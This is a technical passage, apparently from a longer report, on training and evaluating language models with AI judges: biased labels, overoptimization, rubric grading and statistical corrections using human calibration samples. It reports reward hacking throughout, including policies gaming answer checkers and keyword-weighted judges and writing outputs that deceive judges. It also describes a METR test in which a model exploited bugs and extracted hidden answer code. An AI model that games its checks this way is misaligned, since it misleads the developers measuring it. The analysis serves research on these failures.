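The last row differs because reinforcement learning keeps making the higher-scoring answer more likely. Judge A's labels favour the better answer in both groups, so the policy can end up more accurate than the labels. In the group where people want the shorter answer, judge B's labels favour the longer one two to one. The preference model learns the wrong order for that group, and the policy can learn to write the longer answer nearly every time. More labels from judge B would only make the preference model more certain of the wrong order. Training with DPO on the same labels would produce the same behaviour.

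The penalty for moving away from the starting model may not help much. If the labels favour the longer answer two to one, the score gap is 0.69. With β at 0.05, the value Lee and colleagues used, the policy that maximises their formula would multiply the odds of the longer answer by about 500,000. Real training stops well before that point, but it still shifts the model towards longer answers.

The table assumes that the preference model can tell the two groups apart, perhaps because some users ask for brevity. If it can't, even perfect labels will teach it to favour length, since the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs.

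### Random and systematic errors in training

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error in controlled training runs. The researchers trained small open models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a program that marked each answer right or wrong. When the program was accurate, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. The researchers then made the program err on purpose.

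Random errors mostly slowed training. Systematic errors did more damage when they rewarded wrong answers. In one run, the program checking the answers accepted any that contained "Certainly", and in another it accepted any that contained "python". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of such errors, reports final accuracy of 85.6% with an accurate program, 64.3% with the "Certainly" rule and 0.6% with the "python" rule.

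The two words had such different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. A model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but the other model learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by a made-up output.

Egashira and colleagues measured this by comparing the accuracy of answers from early in training that contained a phrase with that of the model's other answers to the same questions. Rewarding a common phrase associated with worse answers tended to make training collapse. When the phrase was associated with better answers, accuracy usually rose for a while and then stalled. Rare phrases associated with worse answers tended to disappear. Longer answers are often better, so a judge that overrates length would probably cause training to stall more often than collapse.

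The initial error rate was a poor guide to the outcome. In another run, the program accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or too low. When the researchers halved the range to allow near misses on one side only, the program made fewer errors at the start, but the final result was worse. The one-sided errors seem to have pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

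Wrongly rejecting good answers was less harmful. When the program rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector fail. Both then got better at arithmetic, though presumably neither developers nor users would want such answers.

These experiments used right-or-wrong rewards and artificial triggers, so they support the distinction between random and systematic errors but don't show how large the effects would be with preference labels. Random errors can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi report that a Qwen model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without errors, while a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed. Random errors can also lower the final result when the developer has a fixed training budget.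 Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the reassuring results may partly reflect that model family's unusual tolerance of errors.

### Optimising an imperfect score

Training amounts to a search for responses that score well, and some responses score well by mistake. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as a sum:

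judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

On this definition, reward hacking is training that increases the average bias. A policy can raise its score by improving its answers or by adding whatever the judge overrates, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two.

The classic measurement comes from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of tests required, so the researchers used a large preference model instead, called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller preference models, called proxies. They then optimised policies against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

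The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the results well:

gold score = d × (α − β × ln d).

Here d is the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point, α sets the early gains, and β controls how fast they fade. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score is 1 when d is 1, peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7, and returns to zero when d is 7.4. A developer watching only the proxy score would see no reason to stop training.

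Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher, but it still fell afterwards. More labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Penalising divergence worked like stopping early and did not raise the best gold score, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Simple noise can't explain the fall. If a response's error is independent of its quality and both follow a normal distribution, then:

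expected gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

When the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is real, so the policy still improves. Gao and colleagues think the fall came mainly from responses unlike any in the proxy's training data.

The models were versions of GPT-3, so the numbers are of historical interest. The labels matched the gold model exactly, so the damage came from the proxies' own mistakes. In AI feedback, the judge's mistakes add to these.

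### Training against judges and rubrics

More recent experiments use a language model as the judge during training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems, with a reward based on a judge's estimated probability that each solution was correct. The judge received the problem and the solution but not the right answer. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start. The table shows results for the smaller policy, which began with 33% accuracy on test problems.

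| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Policy's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |

The judges didn't change during training. They accepted more wrong answers because the policy learned to write the kinds they failed to catch. Many were fluent solutions with a mistake in them. In one, the larger policy set out every step correctly, then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted it.

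Judge errors did not always explain poor accuracy. The smaller policy showed no clear improvement even when Wang rewarded it for answers that were actually correct, so the training may have been too short. The larger policy gained about five points with correct rewards but made no clear gain with any of the judges. The models are tiny by current standards, and a stronger policy might learn more useful mathematics before it learned to exploit a judge's errors.

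*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used somewhat larger models and open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had its own rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. During training, either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b) decided which criteria each answer met. Three frontier models not used in training checked the results.

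Of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, the researchers measured the share that all three checkers rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% over the run with the weak judge. The policy trained with that judge improved on an outside medical benchmark until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gains. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the benchmark score kept rising to the end. The strong judge's results are good evidence that a judge's mistakes need not grow during training.

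Both judges tended to make the same kinds of mistake, but the weak judge made them about seven times as often. Both gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or covered the right topic without making the required point.

Gupta and Joshi describe other cases with little damage. Some programming tests accepted faulty programs and inflated the training reward by about eight points, but accuracy on separate problems was unaffected, and the errors didn't grow over 800 training steps. In an experiment with eight biases deliberately added to a judge, the policy learned to exploit six after 68 to 478 steps, but never exploited the other two. A bias does no harm of this kind if the policy never produces the feature that triggers it, but a developer can't assume a bias is safe just because the policy didn't exploit it in a short run.

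The same thing can happen without changing a model's weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser rewrote a prompt to improve an AI system's explanations. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, so the optimiser's prompt added a stock introduction full of them to every explanation. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the added text was meaningless.

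### Stale preference models

A preference model can also go wrong even when all its training labels are correct. Suppose an early policy writes answers of 50 to 200 words, and the longer ones are usually better. The preference model learns to score longer answers higher. Training then pushes the policy to 400 words, then 800, and none of the labels show that 800 words is too many. Gao and colleagues use a similar example and report seeing optimised models write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

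This is the distribution shift described in the previous section, except that training itself causes it. Lee and colleagues call a preference model affected by this shift "stale". *EvoRS* (2026) concludes that developers have to test a reward on responses the policy generates during training.

Lee and colleagues discuss two remedies. The first, which they describe as time-consuming, is to relabel in rounds. The developer pauses training, has the current policy write new pairs, gets the judge to label them, trains a new preference model and resumes training. In the example, the second round would include pairs with 400-word answers, and the labels could show that the answers had become too long.

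Gao and colleagues calculated how much rounds might help. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same in each, the final gold score rises by β × d × ln k. With the invented values above and a distance of 5, the score would be about 1.0 after one round and 4.4 after four. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it can't hold for every number of rounds, because the score would then rise without limit as rounds were added. It also assumes that the new labels are right. If judge B labels every round, each new preference model will be up to date but still favour length.

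The second remedy is to have the judge score responses directly, which leaves no preference model to become outdated. When Lee and colleagues trained a policy this way, people preferred its summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when they used a preference model with the same small judge. For helpful dialogue, people preferred the responses trained with direct scoring 66% of the time, even though the judge was the same model that the policy started from.

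Direct scoring also avoids position bias, because the judge sees one response at a time. It doesn't correct the judge's other systematic errors, including any preference for length, style or text like its own, or fill gaps in the principles. The judge can also become less accurate as the responses change, even though nobody trained it on the old ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a test, outside reinforcement learning, in which a judge without the right answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones.

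The experiments by Wang and by Mahmoud and colleagues both used direct scoring, so a stale preference model can't explain their results. Direct scoring may make some errors easier to exploit. A preference model learns the judge's general tendencies but may not learn its rare errors, while a policy trained directly on the judge's ratings can come across any of them. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to rate answers highly when they opened that way.

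### Telling a better policy from a better score

Developers need a second measure to find out whether a rising score reflects real improvement. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scored the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It treated a rise in the training judge's scores and a fall in the other judge's as a sign of reward hacking. The paper argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or hide this pattern, because it shifts all of that judge's scores by the same amount.

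That is true of a judge that overscores every response by the same amount. A judge biased towards length overscores responses more as they get longer. If both judges have this bias, both curves can rise while the responses get worse, so people still need to read some of them.

The choice of what to count as a success can matter a great deal. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, published an example that concerns the scoring of software tasks in an evaluation, not preference labels or training. METR was estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

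The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
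| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The outputs were the same in each case, but the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Leaving out the doubtful cases didn't settle which estimate was right, because it left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

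A judge that produces preference labels can also record a success that the developer would not accept. Such mistakes distort the result of an evaluation, and in training they would also reward the behaviour that caused them. A later section covers the GPT-4o update that made the model too flattering.

### Whether a better judge removes the problem

One could argue that these are mostly failures of cheap judges, and that a developer with a good enough judge can stop worrying about them. A fair amount of evidence supports this view, and paying for a better judge is often sensible. Within each model family, Wang's larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers late in training. Mistakes by the strong judge that Mahmoud and colleagues used stayed limited. Gupta and Joshi also cite results in which judges with accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse, while those with 92% or more improved it.

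But a judge's higher accuracy before training doesn't guarantee a better policy. Wang's strongest judge accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at the start and 47% later. Gupta and Joshi describe an answer checker that was far more accurate than a common alternative on a fixed test, yet improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. They also cite a checklist-based judge that did worse than specialised preference models on a benchmark but trained better policies.

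A better judge can also make reward hacking harder to notice. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, judges that did not reason before answering led easily to reward hacking. Policies trained with reasoning judges got high scores from the "gold-standard" judge by learning to write outputs that deceived it. Those outputs also scored well on popular benchmarks that use other models as judges. A developer relying on these scores would have concluded that the better judge had worked.

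Repairing a judge's known weaknesses helps, but the repairs may have to continue indefinitely. Gupta and Joshi describe researchers retraining a judge on the tricks that had fooled it, which prevented all eight collapses seen with the original. A new search then found other tricks that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. Like judges, preference models share systematic errors, and according to *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), combining the models reduces hacking but does not eliminate it.

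The most serious objection is that the error may come from the rubrics rather than the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge against those of the original model. The frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were about one point more complete, but almost three points less concise and nearly one point less accurate.

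About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or content it should avoid. A policy could therefore earn more by adding facts, disclaimers and headings than by checking what it had written. Overall quality fell less than half as much with the strong judge as with the weak one. But even a judge that applied these rubrics perfectly would have rewarded longer answers with more mistakes.

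Mahmoud and colleagues have not shown that the balance of the rubrics caused the decline, because they didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics. The verdicts made without rubrics also came from language models, which may have their own blind spots in medicine. Doctors would have to read the answers to establish which set of verdicts was right.

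## How many human labels a check needs

The number of human labels a check needs depends mainly on how precise the estimate has to be, and very little on the size of the dataset. If a judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs, a random sample of n pairs measures that rate with a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). The margin is about five percentage points with 250 labels and two with 1,540. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

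Extra judge labels can't reduce the number of human labels a check needs, because each checked item needs a human label to compare with the judge's. They can help estimate other things, such as how often people would prefer a new model to an old one. For this, the judge labels every item and people label a few, called the calibration sample. The developer uses that sample to estimate the judge's errors and correct its total.

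### Correcting the judge's total

Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 10,000 prompts and picks A 62% of the time. People then label 200 of these comparisons, chosen at random, and record no ties.

| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pick A | 99 | 17 | 116 |
| People pick B | 25 | 59 | 84 |
| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

If we treat the human labels as correct, A has 116 true wins in the sample, and the judge labelled 99 of them as wins. The judge's accuracy on true wins, q1, is 99/116, or about 0.85. Its accuracy on true losses, q0, is 59/84, or about 0.70.

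The judge's 62% includes real wins that it recognised and losses that it mistook for wins. If p is the judge's rate and θ is the rate at which people would pick A, then:

p = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ).

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (q0 + q1 − 1) × θ + (1 − q0), and rearranging gives the classical correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

In the example, this is (0.62 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.32 / 0.55, or about 58%.

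Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. The correction requires q0 + q1 to be greater than 1, which means the judge has to do better than guessing.

The judge's error depends on the true win rate, so a developer can't subtract four points from every result. With these values of q1 and q0, the judge overstates A's win rate when the true rate is below about 67%. Above that, it understates the rate because A wins so often that the judge mislabels more wins than losses.

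Without a correction, a large set of judge labels can look much more reliable than it is. The usual margin of error for 10,000 labels is about one point, so the developer would report 62% plus or minus one, a range that excludes the right answer. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), intervals calculated from uncorrected predictions missed the true value.

High agreement with people doesn't remove this risk. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that statistical tests on raw judge scores produced too many false positives. For many agreement measures on numeric scores, the risk was highest where agreement is conventionally called "almost perfect". One likely reason is that such a judge adds little random error, so a small bias towards one model can easily look like a real difference.

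### Prediction-powered inference

A second method skips q1 and q0 and estimates the judge's average error directly. The developer takes the judge's average over all the items, then adds the average difference between the human and judge labels in the calibration sample:

estimate = judge's rate on all items + (human rate in sample − judge's rate in sample).

In the example, this is 62% + (58% − 62%) = 58%.

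The human labels alone would also have given 58%, because the judge happened to pick A in 62% of the sample, the same as its overall rate. Suppose instead that people picked A in 61% of the sample and the judge in 65%. The judge's rate in the sample is then three points higher than its overall rate, which suggests that the sample contains too many comparisons that favour A. Prediction-powered inference adjusts for this and gives 62% + (61% − 65%) = 58%, while the human labels alone would give 61%.

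This version trusts the judge too much, because some of the three-point difference comes from the judge's own errors. A tuned version starts with the human rate and makes only part of the adjustment:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on all items − judge's rate in sample).

The best λ depends on how well judge labels predict human labels. In the table, people picked A in 80% of the comparisons where the judge picked A, and in 22% of those where it picked B. The difference is 0.57, and adjusting for the limited number of judge labels lowers λ slightly, to about 0.56. With the second sample, the tuned estimate is 61% + 0.56 × (62% − 65%), or about 59.3%.

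If the judge's labels are unrelated to the human ones, λ is 0 and the developer uses only the human labels. The tuned version is therefore, in principle, never less precise than human labels alone. But the developer also has to estimate λ, which adds some error when the sample is small.

### What the judge labels add

The four methods' estimates would vary by different amounts from one random sample to another. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance, so the first step is to calculate each variance.

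- **Human labels alone.** The variance is θ(1 − θ) / 200 = 0.58 × 0.42 / 200, or 0.00122.
- **Classical correction.** There are three sources of error. The judge's overall rate contributes 0.62 × 0.38 / 10,000 = 0.00002. The estimate of q0 comes from 84 losses and contributes 0.42² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 84 = 0.00044. The estimate of q1 comes from 116 wins and contributes 0.58² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 116 = 0.00037. They add up to 0.00083, which the correction then divides by 0.55², giving 0.00276.
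- **Prediction-powered inference.** The judge's overall rate again contributes 0.00002. People and the judge disagreed on 42 of the 200 items, or 21%, and their rates differed by four points, so the differences contribute (0.21 − 0.04²) / 200 = 0.00104. The total is about 0.00107.
- **Tuned version.** The variance for human labels alone is multiplied by 1 − ρ² × 10,000 / 10,200. Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the human and judge labels, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the judge's label determines the human one. It equals (q0 + q1 − 1)² × θ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p)), or about 0.31. The variance is therefore 0.00122 × 0.69, or 0.00084.

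| Method | 95% margin, in points | Number of human labels with the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.8 | 200 |
| Classical correction | 10.3 | about 90 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.4 | about 230 |
| Tuned version | 5.7 | about 290 |

With the best method, the 10,000 judge labels add as much information as about 90 more human labels. With the classical correction, the developer would have gotten a better estimate by averaging the 200 human labels and ignoring the judge. This correction divides the variance by 0.55², which more than triples it, and the increase is larger the closer a judge is to guessing.

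Whether the gain is worth having depends on what the judge labels cost. A developer that has already produced them for training gets the extra precision at no extra cost. At the old prices in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, buying them just for this estimate would cost about $600, while 90 crowdworker labels would cost about $60. Expert labels are much more expensive, so judge labels could easily be the cheaper option in medicine or law.

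The developer can use the same calculation to plan a check. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), a large set of judge labels reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of roughly ρ². In the example, a margin of three points would take about 1,040 human labels without the judge. Since ρ² is 0.31, multiplying by 1 − 0.31 gives about 715 with the judge. The full formula, which accounts for there being only 10,000 judge labels, gives about 740.

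The developer has to estimate ρ² from a pilot, and a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If the estimate from 50 labels is 0.31, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5, and so could the fraction of human labels saved. It would be sensible to budget for a fairly low ρ² and recalculate as labels come in.

If people and the judge score each model's responses separately, the relevant correlation is between the human and judge values for the difference between two models' scores on the same prompt. Preference labels depend on telling which of two answers to the same prompt is better. A judge can be poor at this and still correlate well with people on each model's scores, because both give higher scores on prompts that tend to produce better answers.

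### The limit on savings

More judge labels would hardly improve the example. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that, for yes-or-no labels and random samples, no unbiased method can do better than the tuned version. However many judge labels there are, they can multiply the value of the human labels by at most:

1 / (1 − ρ²).

The limit here is about 1.46, so adding judge labels can make the 200 human labels equivalent to at most about 291 human labels. The first 10,000 judge labels raise the equivalent number to about 288, and another million would add two or three.

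The paper's subtitle, "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data", refers to the specific case where the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. The multiplier then can't exceed two. For example, suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time and a judge agrees with people on 90% of its answers. The judge is then wrong as often as the model fails. If half of the judge's mistakes are missed failures and half are false alarms, only half of its warnings are right, and adding the judge makes 200 human labels worth about 250.

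The condition is realistic when an older model judges a newer one on questions that are as hard to mark as to answer. It doesn't hold in the example of models A and B, where the judge agrees with people on 79% of comparisons and A wins only 58%. Dorner and colleagues also show that the limit rises to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model. The example fits this case if a loss counts as a mistake, but the actual multiplier is still below 1.5. For two closely matched models, the developer learns more by calculating ρ² than by relying on the factor of two.

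Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. They found that the best possible multiplier stayed below two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Many of the MMLU values were well below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the multiplier, but it stayed below two for the strongest models they evaluated. These judges are from 2024 or earlier. Current judges probably correlate better with the truth on questions with a right answer, but the models they judge have also improved.

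Larger savings are possible where judging is much easier than doing the task, or where developers have enough data to train a specialised judge. The table shows how the value of 200 human labels and 10,000 judge labels depends on the judge's accuracy, assuming that the two models are evenly matched and the judge is equally accurate on wins and losses.

| Judge's accuracy | ρ² | Number of human labels with the same precision |
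|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 208 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 237 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 309 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 537 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 971 |

Most of the benefit comes from the last few points of accuracy, which are hard to reach when people often disagree with each other. Arawjo suggests using a judge for this purpose only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and considers it too poor to use below 0.2. In the table's terms, these thresholds are about 82% and 72% accuracy, and the judge in the example falls between them.

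The agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine how many human labels a judge can save. Suppose A wins 90% of comparisons, and a judge picks A at random 90% of the time without looking at the responses. It agrees with people on 82% of items by chance, and its overall win rate for A is also correct. But its labels are unrelated to the human ones, so they add no information to a calibration sample, and the developer would need the human labels to know that the overall rate was correct.

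High agreement also doesn't guarantee that a judge will rank models correctly. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 79% agreement could overstate one model's score by 21 points and understate another's by the same amount. This is a worst case, and real judges usually distort scores less, but the strongest models often differ by only a few points, so even small errors could change their ranking.

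### When the sample and the working data differ

The comparison so far favours prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the untuned version has a smaller variance than the classical correction in large random samples, unless the judge is perfect. The argument for the classical correction is that it can still work when the calibration sample comes from different data.

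Suppose the developer reuses the old sample of 200 on a new set of comparisons in which A really wins only 40% of the time. The judge is as accurate as before on wins and on losses, so it will pick A in 0.85 × 40% + 0.30 × 60%, or 52%, of the new comparisons.

The classical correction gives (0.52 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.55 = 40%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old difference of four points and gives 48%. That difference is now too small because there are more losses for the judge to mistake for wins, which makes the judge's total 12 points too high.

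Lee, Zeng and colleagues state the assumption behind this. The classical correction remains unbiased when the share of wins differs between the two sets of data, as long as the judge's error rates on true wins and on true losses are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference needs the average difference between human and judge labels to be the same in both sets, and that difference normally changes when the share of wins changes.

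The classical correction's assumption can fail too. Suppose A still wins 58% of the new comparisons, but its losing answers now contain more convincing mistakes, and q0 falls from 0.70 to 0.60. The judge then picks A 66.1% of the time. With the old values of q1 and q0, the classical correction gives about 66%, while prediction-powered inference gives about 62%. Both are too high, and the classical correction is further off because dividing by 0.55 magnifies the error.

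Lee, Zeng and colleagues justify their assumption partly by arguing that developers use the same judge and prompt on both sets of data. That seems optimistic for AI feedback. In Wang's experiments, an unchanged judge accepted more wrong answers as the policy learned to write different ones. An old sample might be good enough when only the mix of stronger and weaker opponents has changed, but new kinds of response require a new sample.

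With a new random sample, there is little reason to choose the classical correction over the tuned version. Chen, Lu and colleagues compared the methods on votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They used 414 to 494 comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges. In each of 1,000 random splits, they used 10% of the votes as the calibration sample and corrected the judges' labels on the rest.

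| Method | Average width of 90% intervals, in points |
|---|---|
| Classical correction | 76 to 96 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 |
| Tuned version | 27 to 30 |

An interval 76 points wide is almost useless for a percentage. The judges were poor, with q0 + q1 between 1.14 and 1.46 (guessing would give 1). However, each calibration sample had only 41 to 49 human votes, and by the standard formula those votes alone would give intervals 23 to 26 points wide. The judges therefore don't seem to have added anything, even with the best method, probably because they were weak and the samples were too small to estimate λ well. Arawjo's software won't report a corrected result with fewer than 15 human labels, which is a sensible minimum but too few for a precise estimate.

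Lee, Zeng and colleagues got a similar result with the classical correction. They estimated q1 and q0 for seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving the older model Alpaca 13B. No judge produced a corrected total with lower variance than the same number of human labels used alone, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. If the two models are evenly matched, a judge has to be right on about 85% of wins and 85% of losses before the classical correction helps. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough.

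### Sampling designs and when to stop

Developers can save some more labels by choosing how many items people label in each part of the data. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes having the judge rate every item first, then having people rate a random sample drawn more heavily from the kinds of item for which the judge predicts human ratings poorly.

Unequal sampling would distort a simple average, so the developer weights each human-minus-judge difference by one divided by the item's chance of selection. If people label one in 15 easy items and one in eight hard items, each labelled easy item counts as 15 items and each labelled hard item as eight. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the developer set the chances of selection and knows them exactly.

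In Kim's example, a study has 1,000 items in two equal groups and needs the precision that 200 human ratings would give. ρ² is 0.8 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. The most efficient plan takes 33 human ratings from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Kim compares this with a plan that takes 195, but that plan puts most of the ratings in the group where the judge is already good. Sampling both groups at the same rate would need about 101 by the same formula, so most of the saving comes from using the judge's ratings, not from sampling the groups at different rates.

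Kim reports similarly modest gains elsewhere. Sampling the groups at different rates reduced the number of human ratings by at most 12.9%, when ρ² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the reduction was barely 2%. A developer may still want to sample the groups separately to learn how the judge does in each, but this is unlikely to save many labels when estimating the overall average.

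These designs fix the number of labels in advance, but people often want to look at the results as they arrive and stop when the answer seems clear. Stopping this way makes an ordinary 95% interval unreliable, because each look is another chance for random variation to produce a convincing result, and people will tend to stop when it does.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, developed a method that allows for this. It works through the items one at a time:

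1. The judges label the new item.
2. A model trained on the human labels so far estimates how uncertain the human answer is.
3. The more uncertain the answer, the higher the probability that a person will label the item. The probability never falls to zero, and a random draw decides.
4. If a person labels the item, the method uses the label to update the estimate and its interval.

The intervals are wide enough that, at the chosen confidence level, all of them contain the true average at once. The developer can therefore stop at any point, including when the interval first becomes narrow enough. On Chatbot Arena data, the method needed about 870 human labels on average to produce an interval ten points wide, about 21% fewer than the next best method, which needed about 1,100.

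Being able to stop at any time requires more human labels. A random sample with a size fixed in advance needs only about 385 for a 95% interval of the same width around an even split, even without a judge. A developer that can set a number and keep to it will usually be better off doing so. Sequential auditing makes more sense when labels arrive gradually and someone has to act on them as soon as the evidence is good enough. It assumes that all items come from one unchanging population, so it isn't suitable for averaging over a policy's responses while training is changing them.

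### Detecting small differences

Even perfectly reliable human labels are a slow way to establish that one model is slightly better than another. Wilson Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple formula for the number of comparisons:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²,

where δ is the distance of the win rate from 50%. It gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, using a test that would raise a false alarm 5% of the time if the models were equally good.

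| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 66 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 52% | 6,575 |

These figures don't include ties. If people call a third of the comparisons ties, the developer needs 50% more comparisons. A judge with the same ρ² as in the example would reduce 731 to a little over 500, given a large enough set of judge labels.

Small differences between models are fairly common. Wilson Lee found that 17.6% of model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena had win rates within ten points of even. On a similar site for comparing code, the figure was 41%. Users also tend to vote more on pairs with a clear winner, so close pairs are probably more common overall than among the well-sampled pairs.

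Wilson Lee proves that concentrating human labels on the prompts that best separate the two models can't help much when the difference between the models is spread thinly across many kinds of prompt, as it was in most of his data. A carefully chosen set of prompts can make a difference easier to detect, and MT-Bench had less variation between prompts than Chatbot Arena did. But the developer then learns only which model does better on those prompts, which may not be the ones users send.

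A small test that finds no significant difference between two models is weak evidence that they are equally good. With 150 comparisons and no ties, a developer has a 90% chance of detecting a win rate of about 63%, but could easily miss one of 55%. A confidence interval is more informative than the significance result alone because it shows which differences the data can't rule out.

### What a calibration sample cannot repair

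Like the length adjustments described earlier, these methods all correct averages and leave individual labels unchanged. In the example, the developer learns that A's win rate is 58% instead of 62%, but not which of the judge's 10,000 labels are wrong. The estimates of q1 and q0 may help the developer decide whether to train on the labels at all. It could also soften the labels to reflect the judge's error rate, but that wouldn't recover the right answer to each comparison.

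The methods also treat the human labels as correct. If the people in the example favour A by five points because its answers are longer, and the judge doesn't share that bias, the correction will add it to the result. A larger sample would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number. The next section deals with errors in human labels.

The sample has to be random, or at least chosen with known probabilities. Suppose people skip the longest responses, where the judge makes most of its mistakes, and the difference between human and judge labels on the remaining items is one point instead of four. Prediction-powered inference will then give 61%, with a margin of error that doesn't account for the skipped items. Weighting can't fix this, because the skipped items had no chance of being included. Labeling 100 random items, including the tedious ones, is better than labeling 1,000 convenient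 ones.

Rare but severe errors are hard to measure even with a perfect random sample and perfect human labels. Suppose people check 300 random items for a serious failure, such as a label that rewards dangerous medical advice, and find none. If the true failure rate is r, the probability of this is (1 − r)^300. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

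(1 − r)^300 = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%.

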